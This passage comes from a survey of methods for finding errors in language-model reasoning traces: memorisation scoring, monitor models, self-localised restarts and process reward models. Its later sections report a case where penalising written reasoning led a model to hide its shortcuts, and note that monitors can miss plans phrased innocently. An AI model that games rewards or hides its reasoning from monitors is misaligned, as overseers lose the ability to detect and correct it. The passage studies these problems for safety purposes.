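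The test favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Bogdan and colleagues' method measures the change in all the predicted probabilities, not just those of the words in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B's low score still suggests that a monitor model that only reads a trace can't reliably tell which steps influenced the others.

### Tracing wrong tokens to the training data

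*Diagnosing Memorization* starts from a wrong token and asks whether the model was following a familiar pattern from its training data. Its method, STIM (source-aware token-level identification of memorization), first finds the longest phrase $w$ just before the token such that $w$ and the token occur together in the training data. It then takes the 20 tokens $x_i$ that the model considered most probable at that position and computes

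$$\text{STIM}_{\text{local}}=\rho\big(P(x_i),\,f(w\,x_i)\big),$$

where $P$ is the model's probability, $f$ is how often the phrase followed by $x_i$ occurs in the training data, and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. A high value means that the model's preferences match the frequencies of common phrases. Two similar scores use influential words from the question and from the earlier output, and the token's overall score is the highest of the three.

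In one example, a model has to count how often a fruit appears in a list and wrongly writes that it is "appearing 5 times". The "5" has a local score of 0.81, which suggests that the model continued a common phrase instead of counting.

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* tested STIM on OLMo 2, a model with public training data. A PRM picked the first faulty step, GPT-4o marked which of its tokens were wrong, and STIM ranked the tokens by score. The top-ranked token was one of those GPT-4o had marked 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a randomly chosen token. On GSM8K problems and less familiar variants of them, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%.

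STIM therefore complements a PRM, which has to find the faulty step first. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Wrong tokens in mathematics are often numbers, so a rule that considers only numbers might do well. A high memorisation score is not in itself a sign of error. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones, and this reversed only on unusual problems, such as those with numbers in base 2.

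STIM has the advantage of suggesting why a token is wrong. Local phrases were the strongest influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. A developer could check this explanation by changing the wording before the token, but only if they can search the training data.

### Monitor models as critics

A monitor model needs only the text of a trace and an instruction. On ProcessBench, the 2024 model o1-mini was better than the best PRM at finding the first error, but the order was reversed for the subtle falsehoods in PRMBench. Current models are much better at mathematics than o1-mini, so monitor models have probably extended their lead on ProcessBench.

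These comparisons mix the effect of the method with differences between the underlying models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids this by using one base model, with the same prompt, both as a judge and as the starting point for a PRM. It concludes that training transfers the judge's ability to evaluate reasoning into the PRM. Zhang and colleagues' best PRMs were also trained on labels that a judge model had confirmed. Some PRMs may therefore be faster versions of a monitor model, in which case agreement between the two is weak evidence that an error is real.

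*Beyond Content Safety* points out that existing evaluators of reasoning steps assume that errors are honest mistakes and mostly work after the trace is finished. It proposes real-time monitoring for manipulated or unsafe reasoning. A monitor model's flexibility should help here. In the cashier's trace, a PRM may accept every line before the false message, but a developer can tell a monitor to look for plans to mislead the buyer. The monitor may still miss a plan that the model describes in innocent terms.

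### Models that locate their own errors

The monitor can also be the model that wrote the trace. Samanta and colleagues had eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their solutions one explicit thought at a time. When told that its answer was wrong, each model had to identify the first faulty thought. A program then deleted that thought and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining trace.

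In the comparison condition, the same text appeared as one continuous passage, and the model had to quote the faulty part. Depending on the model, 36–90% of the restart points came before the first error with numbered thoughts, compared with 17–67% without them. Since the text was the same, numbering the thoughts seems to have made it easier to point to the error.

A guess that is too early also gives a clean restart, so these figures don't measure exact localisation. A model that always named the first thought would score 100%. The larger models did more than name the first thought, since their guesses clustered around the reference location. That location was a consensus of three Claude models, which all agreed on 68% of the traces, so the results measure agreement with other language models more than accuracy.

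Continuations from clean restart points were correct 2.7 times as often as those from other restart points. Leaving an error in place probably makes a correct answer less likely, but errors may also be easier to find in easier problems, which would produce the same pattern.

The models were less reliable when they had to decide whether the answer was wrong. They flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of the right ones. At these rates, if 80% of answers were right, more than half of the flags would be false alarms. Even so, in these experiments the models corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed only 3.9% of the right answers to wrong ones.

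Yang and colleagues give the model a reference solution, which makes it easier for the model to find the first error in its own trace and propose a one-step correction. They then train the model on the text up to the error, followed by the correction. After further reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems was nearly 14% higher than the base model's. A privileged-context score uses the same kind of hint, but Yang and colleagues' model describes the error in words, which people can check.

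### Does self-localisation find places worth changing?

A follow-up study, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), used self-localisation to decide which parts of a failed trace to train on. The model restarts several times from just before the thought it considers wrong, and is trained only on the new text after that point. A second version of the method restarts from a random point.

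Their theory defines a state as improvable if at least one possible next action has an advantage of $\tau$ or more:

$$\max_y A(x,y)\ge\tau.$$

If a fraction $p$ of the states the model visits are improvable, random restarts need about $1/p^2$ times as many samples as restarts made only from states that an ideal test identifies as improvable. If one state in ten is improvable, random restarts need about 100 times as many samples.

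This definition works well on the ticket trace. After S1, the chance of success is already 0.92, so no next step can raise it by more than 0.08. After S2, it is 0.45, and writing the correct 36 would raise it to 0.95. With $\tau=0.3$, the state just before the wrong number is improvable and the state before S2 is not. The largest possible gain is therefore at the false statement, whereas the largest fall was at S2. A per-token reward for the written token alone could not measure this possible gain, because it leaves out what the model could have written instead.

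In practice, the model's own guess at where the error occurred replaces the ideal test. Training from these self-located errors did consistently better than training from random restart points, and on programming problems the model learned two to three times as fast. Since both versions restart and resample, the difference is evidence that the chosen locations are useful. Some of them still leave an error in place, and Samanta and colleagues report that restart points with no earlier error led to correct answers nearly twice as often.

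### When a diagnostic becomes a training target

Developers use many of these scores for training as well as diagnosis, which can make them less useful for finding errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

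Training against a PRM can also teach a model to write text that the PRM overrates. Developers can protect against this by keeping a second PRM out of training and using it only for diagnosis. A second PRM does not solve the problem in Google's example, because even a PRM or monitor model never used in training has little to detect if the reasoning no longer mentions a shortcut.

Activations might still contain what the text leaves out. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic runs monitors built on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It has also found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and has shifted its focus to safety work that can pay off within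 18 months.

Probes predict failures fairly well but have not located them better than a simple rule. Training against a probe could also change the activations it reads. Yuan and colleagues did not test what happens to their signal when a model trains on it. A probe not used in training is therefore the safer diagnostic, although other training may still change the activations and make the probe less accurate.

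### The four approaches side by side

The figures in the table come from different tests and do not rank the approaches.

| | Token and step rewards | Probes | Attribution methods | Monitor models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text for a PRM, token probabilities for an implicit reward | Activations | Token probabilities for AttriCoT, the whole network for CRV, searchable training data for STIM | Text |
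| Cost | One or two passes after training, many rollouts for direct measurement | Very low after training | One pass per unit for AttriCoT, very high for CRV | One or more generated reviews per trace |
| Resolution | Token or step | Any token in principle, usually a step or a whole trace | Token for STIM, step for CRV, links between steps for AttriCoT | Usually a step or a quoted passage |
| Evidence | F1 of 78.3 for the best PRM on ProcessBench | AUC of 0.81 to 0.95 for wrong answers in the strongest results, but no single probe beat the length rule at naming the step | AUC of 0.70 for wrong GSM8K steps with CRV, and 31% of STIM's top-ranked tokens were wrong | F1 of 87.9 for o1-mini on ProcessBench |
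| Typical failure | A fall in the wrong place, or a high score for text that only looks right | Recognising hard problems instead of errors, and poor transfer | Finding an influential step that is correct, and poor transfer for CRV | Missing what the trace doesn't mention, and false alarms |
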